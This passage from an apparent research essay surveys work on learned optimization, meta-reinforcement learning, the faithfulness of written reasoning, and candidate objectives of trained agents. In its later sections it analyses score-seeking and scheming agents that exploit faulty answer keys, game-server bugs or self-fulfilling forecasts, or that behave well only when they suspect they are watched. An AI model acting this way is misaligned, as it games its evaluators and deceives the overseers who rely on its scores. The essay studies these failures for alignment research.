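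2. It tries 17 × 17, which gives $n = 0$, and rejects this because $n$ must be positive.
3. It tries 1 × 289, which gives $n = 12$ and $m = 145$.
4. It substitutes these numbers back into the original expression and confirms that they work.

This is much closer to the plan-evaluating strategy than anything in the rhyme studies, because it includes two explicit candidates, a consequence worked out for each, and a test that eliminates one of them. The test comes from the question, as we'd expect if $U$ depends on $c$.

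### Did reward create these habits?

DeepSeek-AI gives prediction much of the credit. The pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning. The company says this allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. For the training formula to work, the model must already succeed occasionally. If all 16 responses to a question are wrong, they receive the same accuracy reward, so there is no better answer to reinforce.

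In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much reinforcement learning adds. They gave each model $k$ attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

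A base model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 independent attempts. Training might raise its success rate on that problem to 60 per cent, which is a large practical improvement but adds almost nothing to the set of problems it can solve. If training also reduces its success rate on another problem from 2 per cent to zero, that set shrinks. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. When the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems it rarely got right, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

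This is good evidence that those training runs mostly amplified existing habits, but it doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training or repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) states that training with a curriculum can produce them.

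Reinforcement learning can change an agent's strategy by amplifying behavior the base model already shows, so the difference between creating and amplifying behavior matters less when the question is what strategy the agent uses. A base model that checks its work once in a hundred responses is imitating the occasional careful writer. If reinforcement learning makes it check its work on nearly every hard problem, checking has become its method, even though the base model could already do every step.

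### Does the text drive the answer?

Written reasoning can look like plan evaluation without affecting the answer. The network might choose an answer internally and then write an argument that leads to it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a line that led to "rabbit". Maar and colleagues cite earlier findings that models do this when a prompt pushes them towards a wrong answer. A model's description of its own method can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum and working out its last digit in parallel. When they asked the model how it got 95, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

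In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by cutting the reasoning off at different points and making the model answer immediately. If its eventual answer is just as likely after the first few words as after the whole text, the rest of the reasoning made no difference. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding correct answers. The causal importance of the reasoning fell during training on 19 of the 40, and at the end it was close to zero on 18.

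The researchers also trained copies of the model to answer without any written reasoning. On puzzles where the reasoning had little causal effect on the answer and a second model couldn't work out the answer from it, these copies did about as well as the originals. On the other puzzles, the models that reasoned in writing were an average of 18 percentage points more accurate. This gap is the best evidence here that a model can use the text to reach its answer. In geometry problems, for example, the text contained the slopes and intersection points. In some matrix puzzles, it shrank to a vague plan even as accuracy improved.

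Cutting a model's written reasoning short can underestimate how much the answer depends on it. If a model finds the answer through a real search in the first tenth of its reasoning and spends the rest checking, the answer will barely change at most cut-off points, and the score will be low. The tests also used small models and mostly short puzzles. A problem that needs more sequential steps than a single pass through the model allows should force the model to rely more on what it has written.

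Here too, the model's existing abilities affected the outcome. Reasoning that had some causal importance before training was more likely to have it afterwards. For eight kinds of puzzle on which the reasoning had become almost irrelevant, the researchers first trained the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model, without the final answers. After the same reinforcement learning, the causal importance score rose from about 0.05 to about 0.4, and accuracy also improved. Rewarding causal importance directly raised it without any worked explanations and left accuracy about the same. A reward for correct answers is therefore compatible with a model that evaluates its options in writing and with one that only appears to.

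## Does training on a mixture of tasks produce one strategy for all of them?

The Sokoban and chess networks each learned a single game. The budget model predicts that variety in tasks favours a shared strategy. If so, the effect should appear in agents whose task changes from one episode to the next. Modern experiments on such agents began in 2016 with meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns new ones quickly.

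### Agents that learn to learn

The simplest test is a bandit problem. The agent has several levers, called arms, and each gives a reward with a fixed but unknown probability. To do well, the agent has to try the arms for long enough to find a good one and then stop experimenting.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries memory between steps, on a long series of randomly generated bandits. At each step the network received its last action and the resulting reward. Its memory lasted while it played one bandit and reset before the next. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the weights to raise the total reward from each bandit. The weights stayed fixed while the network played a bandit, so it could learn about that bandit only through its memory. Exploration earned no separate reward, but an agent that will spend several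 episodes in the same environment already has a reason to explore it early, as the review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network earned 83.5 on average. Random play earned 49.9, and the Gittins index, a method statisticians designed for this problem, earned 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, however, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate its choices, so it could represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not produced it.

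Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained similar agents on tasks with more structure. In one task, nine of the 11 arms gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the last gave between 0.1 and 1, with the amount indicating which arm gave 5 (0.2 meant arm 2). After training, the agent pulled the informative arm first, although any other arm would have given a higher reward on average, and pulled the arm that gave 5 next.

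The strategies were fitted to the training tasks. Some agents trained only on pairs of arms whose chances of paying out added up to 1, so a loss on one arm was evidence that the other paid out more often. These agents did worse than agents trained on unrelated arms when both were tested on unrelated arms, and better when both were tested on linked arms. In both papers the policy could also observe the reward, which is unusual. When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward from the policy's observations, performance fell to chance.

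### What the best strategy would be

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this kind of training can produce nearly optimal behaviour. Each episode starts with the choice of a task $\theta$, which occurs with probability $P(\theta)$, and the network never learns directly which task it has. If its job is to predict the next observation $x_t$ from the earlier ones, $x_{<t}$, the strategy with the lowest average loss is

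$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}).$$

Training on samples from many tasks favours a single strategy, Bayesian prediction, which averages the predictions for all the possible tasks and gives more weight to tasks that fit the observations so far. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because the training penalises any other way of predicting.

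Suppose the task is to predict the next toss of a coin that is equally likely to have any bias. The probability of heads is then the number of heads so far plus 1, divided by the number of tosses so far plus 2. After three heads and a tail, in any order, it is 4/6. A network therefore needs to remember only two counts, heads and tails. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of 10 tosses and plotted its memory states, which formed a grid that closely resembled the grid of possible counts.

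For an agent that acts, the equivalent is the policy with the highest expected reward given what the agent's history reveals about the task. The argument assumes that training finds the best strategy the network can represent, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. The shortfall with 50 arms in *RL²* shows how this assumption can fail. The argument also doesn't cover histories longer than those in training.

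Even if the assumption holds, we can use it to predict only which choices the network will make, not how it computes them. A network could store the right action for every pair of counts. A network that trains on games, questions and forecasts also doesn't need to infer which kind of task it has, because the task description specifies it. Three unrelated procedures, one for each kind of task, could therefore be jointly optimal. The network needs to learn within an episode only about what the description omits, such as an opponent's style.

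### Search or control?

In 2020, the forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* started a dispute over whether such agents are evidence of mesa-optimization. The post was about the work of Botvinick, who co-wrote *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Much of the dispute concerned the difference between search and control. A controller reacts directly to its situation instead of comparing possible actions, as a thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold.

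One of the tasks in Wang and colleagues' paper showed the agent two unfamiliar images, one of which always earned a reward. From the second trial on, the trained agent always chose the rewarded image. In the replies to the post, Nevan Wichers pointed out that a very simple heuristic could do almost as well: usually pick the image that has recently earned the most reward, and occasionally pick at random. That heuristic doesn't involve scoring possible actions with a utility function. Another commenter replied that these networks track the statistics a Bayesian would need, which is more than repeating whatever last worked. This seems right, but it concerns how the agent keeps track of its evidence, and a simple rule could then use that evidence to choose the action.

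Rohin Shah went further and said the results gave roughly zero evidence that the networks had learned to search. The best policy for a bandit has to depend on past rewards, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so anyone who had worked out the best policy would have expected the result. He accepted calling what the network had learned a learning algorithm, but argued that behaviour in training can't show whether a network searches.

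The post's author answered that one of the experiments was designed to detect planning. In this "two-step task", action A usually leads to room 1 and action B usually leads to room 2, but each leads to the other room a quarter of the time. In any one episode, one room pays out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Suppose the agent takes A, lands in room 2 and gets a reward. An agent that only repeats rewarded actions will take A again, while one that takes into account where each action usually leads will switch to B. The trained agent switched, which neuroscientists conventionally treat as a sign of planning with a model.

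However, Wang and colleagues suspected that their network was not planning. They note that a model-free system can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation in a suitable way. Only the room that gives the reward changes between episodes, so a network could track which room that is and store one response for each case, without predicting where an action will lead. They also mention earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes, a more varied set of tasks, came closer to explicit planning.

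The post's author found it hard to imagine how the maze-solving agent in *RL²* could find exits reliably without doing something that deserves to be called search. Shah replied that if "search" is that broad, any generally intelligent policy is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment could make this more or less likely. Hubinger agreed that the results were not new evidence for mesa-optimization, although the 2019 paper on learned optimization had described this work as the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers.

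Shah was right about the evidence. But the line between search and control may matter less than the dispute suggests, because one could perhaps build a good approximation to search entirely out of parts that only do control, as another commenter observed. The Sokoban network, whose squares mostly react to their neighbours, looks like an example. Researchers learned how it works by tracing its weights and activations, which nobody in the dispute had done for the bandit agents.

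### From memorising to learning

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) varied the number of training tasks to test how many it takes before a network stops memorising. They used image classification rather than reinforcement learning. To create each task, they took a standard set of handwritten digits, scrambled the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffled the labels, so that in one task every 3 might have the label 7. A transformer saw a series of scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next one. Its weights stayed fixed during each series.

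As the number of training tasks grew, the transformer went through three phases:

1. With few tasks, it memorised them all. Seeing more examples in a series didn't improve its answers.
2. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which of its training tasks it had. It improved during a series, but only on those tasks.
3. With many tasks, it learned from the examples themselves. It now improved on new scramblings, and even on pictures of clothing, although it had trained only on digits.

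The last phase required at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network. After training on digits, the transformer reached 62 per cent accuracy on clothing from 99 examples, compared with 51 per cent for ordinary gradient descent on the same examples. On colour photographs, the transformer reached only 19 per cent, while guessing would give 10 per cent.

The budget model predicts this pattern, with stored answers for few tasks and a general procedure for many. The experiment also supports a doubt about that model, that gradient descent may not be able to reach a general procedure by small improvements. When Kirsch and colleagues trained on many tasks, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Adding tasks made this plateau longer, so a network with too many tasks could still be stuck on it when training ended. Using the same label order in part of every batch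 removed the plateau, apparently because it gave the network something easy to memorise first.

Across architectures, how well a network learned correlated more strongly with the amount of information it could carry forward in memory than with its number of parameters. A recurrent network with a small memory reached 25 per cent on new scramblings of the digits, while the transformer reached 74 per cent.

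We can't apply the figure of 8,192 to other kinds of training. Every task here was a version of the same problem, so one method was bound to work for all of them, but that may not be true of a mixture of chess, arithmetic and forecasting. The procedure also has a fixed objective, predicting the label, much like the squared-error procedure von Oswald and colleagues found in their transformers.

DeepMind trained agents on a much wider range of tasks. Its XLand project (2021) generated three-dimensional worlds and games for simulated players, and gave the agent a description of its goal in each game. After training, the agent could make progress in many games it had never played. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) combined a later version of XLand with meta-reinforcement learning. The agent often had to discover hidden rules, such as what happens when two objects touch. With its weights fixed,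 it worked out many unfamiliar tasks in a handful of attempts, about as fast as human players. These results are again evidence about behaviour, but they are stronger evidence of flexibility than the bandit results because both the goals and the rules varied. However, every task took place in the same kind of simulated world, with the same body and controls, which is the case where Wentworth's argument for general-purpose search works best.

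### Language-model agents that get a second try

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. It introduces a training method, LaMer, and tests it on a model with 4 billion parameters. The model gets up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do next, which it can read during the next attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each attempt separately. LaMer also gives the first attempt credit for later success, so a reward of 1 on the second attempt adds 0.6 to the first attempt's return. This means a failed early attempt can be worth making if it reveals something useful.

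For a fair comparison, the researchers gave ordinary reinforcement learning the same number of attempts per training update. They tested Sokoban, Minesweeper and Webshop, a simulated online store. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and within three attempts, alongside results for the best ordinary method.

| Environment | Ordinary RL, first attempt | Ordinary RL, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
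|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

LaMer's first attempts were worse in Minesweeper and Webshop, where the agent can't see everything at the start and can gain by exploring. Ordinary training made the model's attempts much more alike, so extra attempts rarely helped it. Part of LaMer's advantage could therefore come from more varied attempts, but the reflections also mattered. In Sokoban, agents that could read only their reflections solved 56.4 per cent of levels, compared with 34.8 per cent for agents that could read only a record of their earlier attempts. Nothing is hidden in Sokoban, so the reflections probably helped by correcting bad plans.

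Jiang and colleagues tested transfer in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. The success rate for cooling an object and putting it away was 58.1 per cent with ordinary training and 81.0 per cent with LaMer. For finding two objects and putting both away, the rates were 36.0 and 50.2 per cent. LaMer also stayed ahead when the researchers made two games harder, leading by 10 points with the most boxes in Sokoban and by 5 points with the most mines in Minesweeper.

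This is good evidence that a way of using failed attempts can carry over to new tasks, but the new tasks were similar to the training tasks. Cooling an object and putting it away closely resembles the training chore of heating an object and putting it away. Jiang and colleagues conclude only that the method generalises to harder versions of an environment and to fairly similar environments. This leaves open whether training on Sokoban makes a model better at online shopping.

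### From simple games to mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between much less similar tasks. They trained language models on three small text-based games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a negotiation game about trading resources. Each model played against itself, wrote out its reasoning before every move and received a reward only when the game ended. They then tested it on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning that were not part of this training. As a control, they trained copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives average scores on the eight benchmarks.

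| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on tic-tac-toe and poker surprisingly helped with mathematics, but the variety of games contributed little. The smallest Qwen model reached 43.4 after training on Kuhn poker alone, and adding the other two games added only 1.1 points. The gains from game training were also much smaller in the last two models, which had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason.

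The quality of the opponent mattered more. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Against a fixed opponent, the model improved for a while and then levelled off, apparently because it had found weaknesses to exploit. Its win rate against one fixed opponent, a version of Google's Gemini, rose from zero to 62.5 per cent, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Getting better at a game is evidently not enough to produce the transfer to reasoning.

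Transfer between games was uneven. The researchers trained a separate specialist in each game and tested all of them against another version of Gemini. The negotiation specialist won 16.8 per cent of its poker games, down from 21.5 per cent before training. The specialists also played each other at Pig Dice, a game of chance that none of them had practised. The poker specialist won 91.7 per cent of its games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1 per cent. We wouldn't expect such a large gap in so simple a game if training on one game had produced a planner that worked in any other.

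### Three explanations of transfer

A model that improves at mathematics after training on games might have acquired a planner that it uses for both. It might instead have learned habits of reasoning that help with both, such as going through cases one by one. Or the training might only have made it better at using what it already knew, for example by getting it to answer in the right format and finish its working.

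The last explanation accounts for many of the results in *SPIRAL*. Before training, the smallest Qwen model won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and poker against Gemini than a player that moved at random, which suggests that it often failed to produce a sensible move. It won 0.2 per cent of games of Pig Dice, but more than 97 per cent after training on any one of the three games. The ordinary instruction-trained version of the model also won more than 97 per cent without any of this game training, and its average across six games was within two points of the best game-trained model's. The explanation also fits the small gains in models that had already had instruction training. It fits less well with the finding that training against random opponents brought no benefit, since practice in answering properly shouldn't require a strong opponent.

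The method Yue and colleagues used on models trained by reinforcement learning could test this further. It would give the model from before the game training a hundred or more attempts at the same mathematics problems. If that model can solve them, the games mostly made existing abilities more reliable. They would not have taught the model mathematics it could not do before, but they could still have changed its usual strategy.

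Liu and colleagues offer some direct evidence about shared habits. They had another language model look for three patterns of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions. In one poker game, the model calculated that it would lose 2 chips on average by calling and 1 by folding, so it folded. This written plan evaluation carried over least of the three patterns. Case-by-case analysis carried over best, and a model can do it without comparing the value of different actions.

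These counts show that the same patterns appear in both places, but not that they cause the improvement. The researchers came closer to testing for a cause when they removed a correction that measured each result against the norm for that game and role. The model then stopped writing out its reasoning, and its benchmark score fell from 44 to 40 per cent. The change also made training less stable, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the missing reasoning. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the model on the same games, one with written reasoning and one without, and compare their gains in mathematics. Cutting the reasoning short on mathematics problems, as Yu and colleagues did with puzzles, would then show whether the answers depend on the habit the model learned in games.

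Testing for a shared planner requires looking inside the network. Researchers could find the components that represent future moves in a game, disable them, and see whether the model also gets worse at multi-step mathematics. If one planner serves both tasks, it should, especially on problems that require comparing several approaches. Maar and colleagues found that rhyme-planning heads were of little use in answering questions, but this is only weak evidence against a shared planner because it comes from one model and a very limited kind of planning.

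Every agent in *SPIRAL* trained to win, so another test would be to change the goal. Researchers could invent a game, so that the model could not have read about it, train the model to win, and then ask it to lose or to finish with a particular piece in a particular corner. A network with a general planner should adapt at once, because it needs only a new $U$ and can keep its world model. Rules for winning would be useless or harmful. A habit of going through cases would help somewhat if the model could also tell which outcomes now count as good.

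## What is the objective of an agent that will pursue whatever task it is given?

An agent that could switch from winning a game to losing it on request would plan with a different $U$ each time, so it is unclear which $U$, if any, counts as its own. Rohin Shah raised this problem in the comments on Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, where he distinguished two ways a trained agent could use search.

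One agent decides which subgoals would be useful, turns each into a problem that its search routine can solve, runs the routine and acts on the result. The other agent is a single search. It converts its input into a description of the state of the world, searches for the plan that best achieves a goal stored in its weights, and takes the plan's first step. That goal is clearly a mesa-objective. Shah had assumed that "mesa-optimizer" referred only to the second kind of agent, and asked what the first agent's mesa-objective would be.

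Wentworth had in mind roughly the agent with a routine. He argued that since the routine calls itself to solve subproblems, changing what the agent pursues would require changing only the "outermost call", which all the other calls serve. Applied to Shah's question, this argument implies that the agent's mesa-objective is the goal of the outermost call.

Knowing where to look for the objective doesn't tell us what it is. Wentworth's example of a general problem-solver is someone he knows whose job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting moderation policies for a website and shipping books abroad by Christmas. We can't tell from the list whether this person cares about each task, works for the salary, or has some larger project that the job serves. The same uncertainty applies to a network that plays games, answers questions and makes forecasts on request.

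### Four candidate objectives

The outermost goal of such a network could take at least four forms:

1. A task-follower tries to carry out the task as described. It maximises $U(\text{outcome}; c)$, a task-conditioned objective whose content changes with the task description $c$.
2. A score-seeker tries to get the highest score. Its objective is $U = R(\text{outcome})$, where $R$ is the number the grader records. The task description is no longer part of $U$. It matters only as evidence that $M$ uses to predict what the grader will accept.
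3. A fixed-goal agent wants something else and solves tasks as a means to it. Its objective is $U = V(\text{outcome})$, where $V$ might measure the number of paperclips in the distant future. It solves tasks because developers keep and deploy networks that score well.
4. A patchwork agent has no single objective. The closest formula is $\sum_k w_k(c,o)\,U_k(\text{outcome})$, in which the weights $w_k$ depend on the situation, so different goals dominate in chess and in arithmetic. Some of the pieces may be plain rules with no $U$ at all.

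*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses similar categories. Its "fitness-seekers" want reward or something closely tied to it, such as influence over how the deployed model behaves. "Schemers" want that influence to pursue a further goal, and "kludges" are collections of narrower motivations that together earn a high reward. It also discusses the motivations developers intend, which today mostly means following instructions. However, it uses "motivation" only to describe and predict behaviour, without claiming that anything inside the network resembles one. A network could therefore be a fitness-seeker without having a mesa-objective as Hubinger and colleagues define it.

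"Score" could mean the number stored in a log file or the number that training uses to update the network, and a network might have either as its objective. If the network alters only the log file, training doesn't reinforce what it did. A network that aims to raise the number in the log file therefore does well in training only as long as its best way to raise that number is to do the tasks.

### Why they look the same in training

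If every answer key is right, every game server records the true winner, and no forecast affects the event it is about, then the plan that best fulfils the task also gets the highest score. If developers deploy the networks with the highest scores, that plan is also the best one for a fixed-goal agent, and training will have tuned a patchwork agent's pieces to produce it. So all four kinds of agent answer 408 when asked for 17 × 24. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that the distinction between them still matters, because the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different behaviour in deployment.

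Even an observer who knows an agent's objective may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to produce as many good outcomes as possible. The AI has learned exactly how each treatment works out for its current patients, but then has to treat patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure. The paper describes two causal models that fit all the existing data equally well but make opposite predictions about the new patients.

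| | Good outcomes so far | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour sometimes rules out certain choices, mainly when the new condition was already common in training. Here only 40 per cent of the earlier patients had the improved blood pressure, which isn't enough to rule out either treatment.

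A surprising choice in a new situation can therefore come from an unexpected $M$ as well as an unexpected $U$. The best situations for learning about $U$ are those in which the candidate objectives favour different actions and the agent clearly understands the consequences of each.

### Three cases that separate them

In the first case, the answer key, taken from a textbook, misprints 17 × 24 as 418, and the network knows about the misprint. In the second, a chess server records a win for any player who sends a malformed move, and the network has read the server's code. In the third, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and its readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. This last example comes from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023).

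| Agent | Wrong answer key | Scoring bug | Forecast of a bank run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-follower | 408 | Plays chess | A forecast that is accurate once published |
| Score-seeker | 418 | Sends the malformed move | The forecast with the highest expected score, accurate or not |
| Fixed-goal agent | 418 if it needs the score, otherwise whatever helps its goal | Uses the bug if the win is worth the risk of getting caught | The forecast whose effects best serve its goal |
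| Patchwork agent | Probably 408, unless training rewarded copying such errors | Uses the bug only if a similar trick worked in training | Probably its usual estimate, ignoring the forecast's effect |

The entries for the task-follower depend on how it reads the task. If it takes "give the correct answer" to mean "give the answer in the key", it will write 418, like the score-seeker. Developers could tell the two apart by telling the network that the key is wrong and asking for the true product.

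Such errors in training favour the score-seeker. If 2 per cent of the answer keys are wrong in ways a network can predict, a perfectly truthful network scores 98 per cent and a score-seeker can reach 100. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the same point about coding tasks with faulty tests: an agent that cares only about passing the valid tests gets less reward than one that also passes the faulty ones.

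Honest play on the chess server is only weak evidence that an agent is a task-follower. A patchwork agent may also play honestly if it never came across this kind of bug in training and so never learned to exploit it. According to the same post, many current models probably finish training without learning certain kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

A fixed-goal agent might also play honestly if it suspected that the developers were watching. The post describes how developers could tell it from a score-seeker by credibly offering a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that cares only about reward will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it, while an agent that wants to keep its influence has a reason to refuse.

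### Forecasts that change the event

In the earlier forecasting example, the best plan was always to report the probability that $M$ assigned to the event. This no longer holds when the forecast affects the event. Oesterheld and colleagues suppose that if the AI announces a probability $p$ of a bank run, the actual probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

A forecast is a fixed point if $f(p) = p$, meaning it is accurate once people have reacted to it. There are three fixed points here, and we can calculate the expected score of each using the rule from the earlier example, 1 minus the squared error.

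| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.922 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.910 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.760 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.910 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.946 |

A score-seeker would announce that a run is certain. This overstates the danger, but it also makes a run very likely, and near-certain events are easy to predict. If a task-follower's task is to give an accurate probability, then 10, 60 and 90 per cent all fulfil it equally well, and $c$ does not specify that it should prefer the forecast that lets the bank survive. A task-conditioned objective can thus leave an important choice to whatever breaks the tie.

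The scoring rule in this example is proper, so it rewards honest forecasts as long as forecasts don't influence events. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that proper rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. For yes-or-no events, some rules keep the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as one likes, provided the forecast's influence is limited. But these rules make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, and they can still give one fixed point a higher score than another. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

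Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) imagine a government that imposes social distancing whenever a forecaster puts the chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak above one half. An outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it, so every forecast is wrong. The researchers propose asking for conditional forecasts of what will happen with distancing and what will happen without it. The correct answers don't depend on what the forecaster says.

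However, a score-seeker can still manipulate the choice between the options. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a decision-maker who wants an outcome that has a 50 per cent chance after one action and a 25 per cent chance after another. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster reports honestly, the decision-maker takes the better action and the expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives the better action a 20 per cent chance, the decision-maker takes the other one, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because the result is easier to predict. Hudson's remedy is to score two forecasters against each other. Making the world more predictable then raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains an advantage from it.

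Checking a forecaster's record may not reveal such steering. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can shape outcomes and still pass demanding tests of calibration, which check that events happen about as often as the forecasts imply. A record can also improve without any skill. In an experiment with 201 people in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), an AI predicted over five rounds whether each participant would take one box or two. When it always predicted two boxes, participants changed their behaviour and its predictions became more accurate.

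Whether a trained forecaster would steer depends on its mesa-objective as well as its training. A network that learns only from past events never gets a higher score by influencing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each training update treats the outcome probabilities as given, training can settle on a fixed point without favouring the fixed points that score best. Hudson points out that a network could still steer if it had learned to search over possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score. Its base objective would never have rewarded steering, but its mesa-objective would give it a reason to steer as soon as it knew that people were reading its forecasts.

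### Setting the target directly

If an agent has an outermost goal, developers might be able to replace it. Wentworth's post proposes doing this in three steps, assuming very good tools for reading a network's internals:

1. Find the network's own concept of whatever it should aim for, such as what the user intends.
2. Find its general-purpose search process.
3. Set the input of the search to that concept.

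This would remove the inner alignment problem, because developers would choose the mesa-objective themselves, but they would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in a network's internal concepts than "human values". He thinks developers would probably have to repeat the procedure during training, while the search was only partly formed. He doesn't consider the proposal safe enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

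The proposal assumes that the network has a usable concept of the target and a search process that accepts new goals. Shah doubted that the systems that matter would have such a search process, and also preferred methods that remain useful when interpretability tools are weak. For example, in a debate between two AIs, one could point out that the other was thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody could locate a search process.

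Shah also asked why gradient descent wouldn't already have put a fixed concept of reward in the part that chooses goals, if developers can overwrite that part with a fixed concept without crippling the agent. Wentworth's answer about the outermost call explains why the search routine has to stay flexible, but not why the outermost goal would be anything other than reward. So an agent with a flexible search routine could still be a score-seeker.

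A separate difficulty is that the network's heuristics may suit only its old goals. The commenter who gave the Stockfish example expected a retargeted system to lose to unmodified ones by much more than a factor of ten in efficiency. Another commenter replied that developers could retarget all the relevant systems, which would then pursue the new goal inefficiently but well enough. Training on many tasks should reduce the problem, but serving a user's long-term interests may be quite unlike any of those tasks.

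The four candidates would also respond differently to the procedure. A task-follower's target is the current task description, so permanently replacing it would stop the agent from taking new tasks unless the new target was something like "do what the user intends". A score-seeker or fixed-goal agent would have one stable target to find and replace. A patchwork agent has no outermost call, and editing one of its goals would leave the others in place. One commenter suggested that reading the target would be valuable even if editing it failed, because developers could retrain the network and check whether it had learned a better target.

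### Editing goals in trained networks

The first detailed attempt to find a goal inside a trained network used one that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, and when it was elsewhere the network sometimes went to the corner instead. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found 11 channels about halfway through the network that tracked the cheese's location. When they raised one activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 in the layer, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

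The control was only partial. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with no cheese, the modified network took each step towards the chosen square with an average probability of about 0.65. Editing all 11 channels raised this to about 0.70, and putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. The network was harder to steer to squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner.

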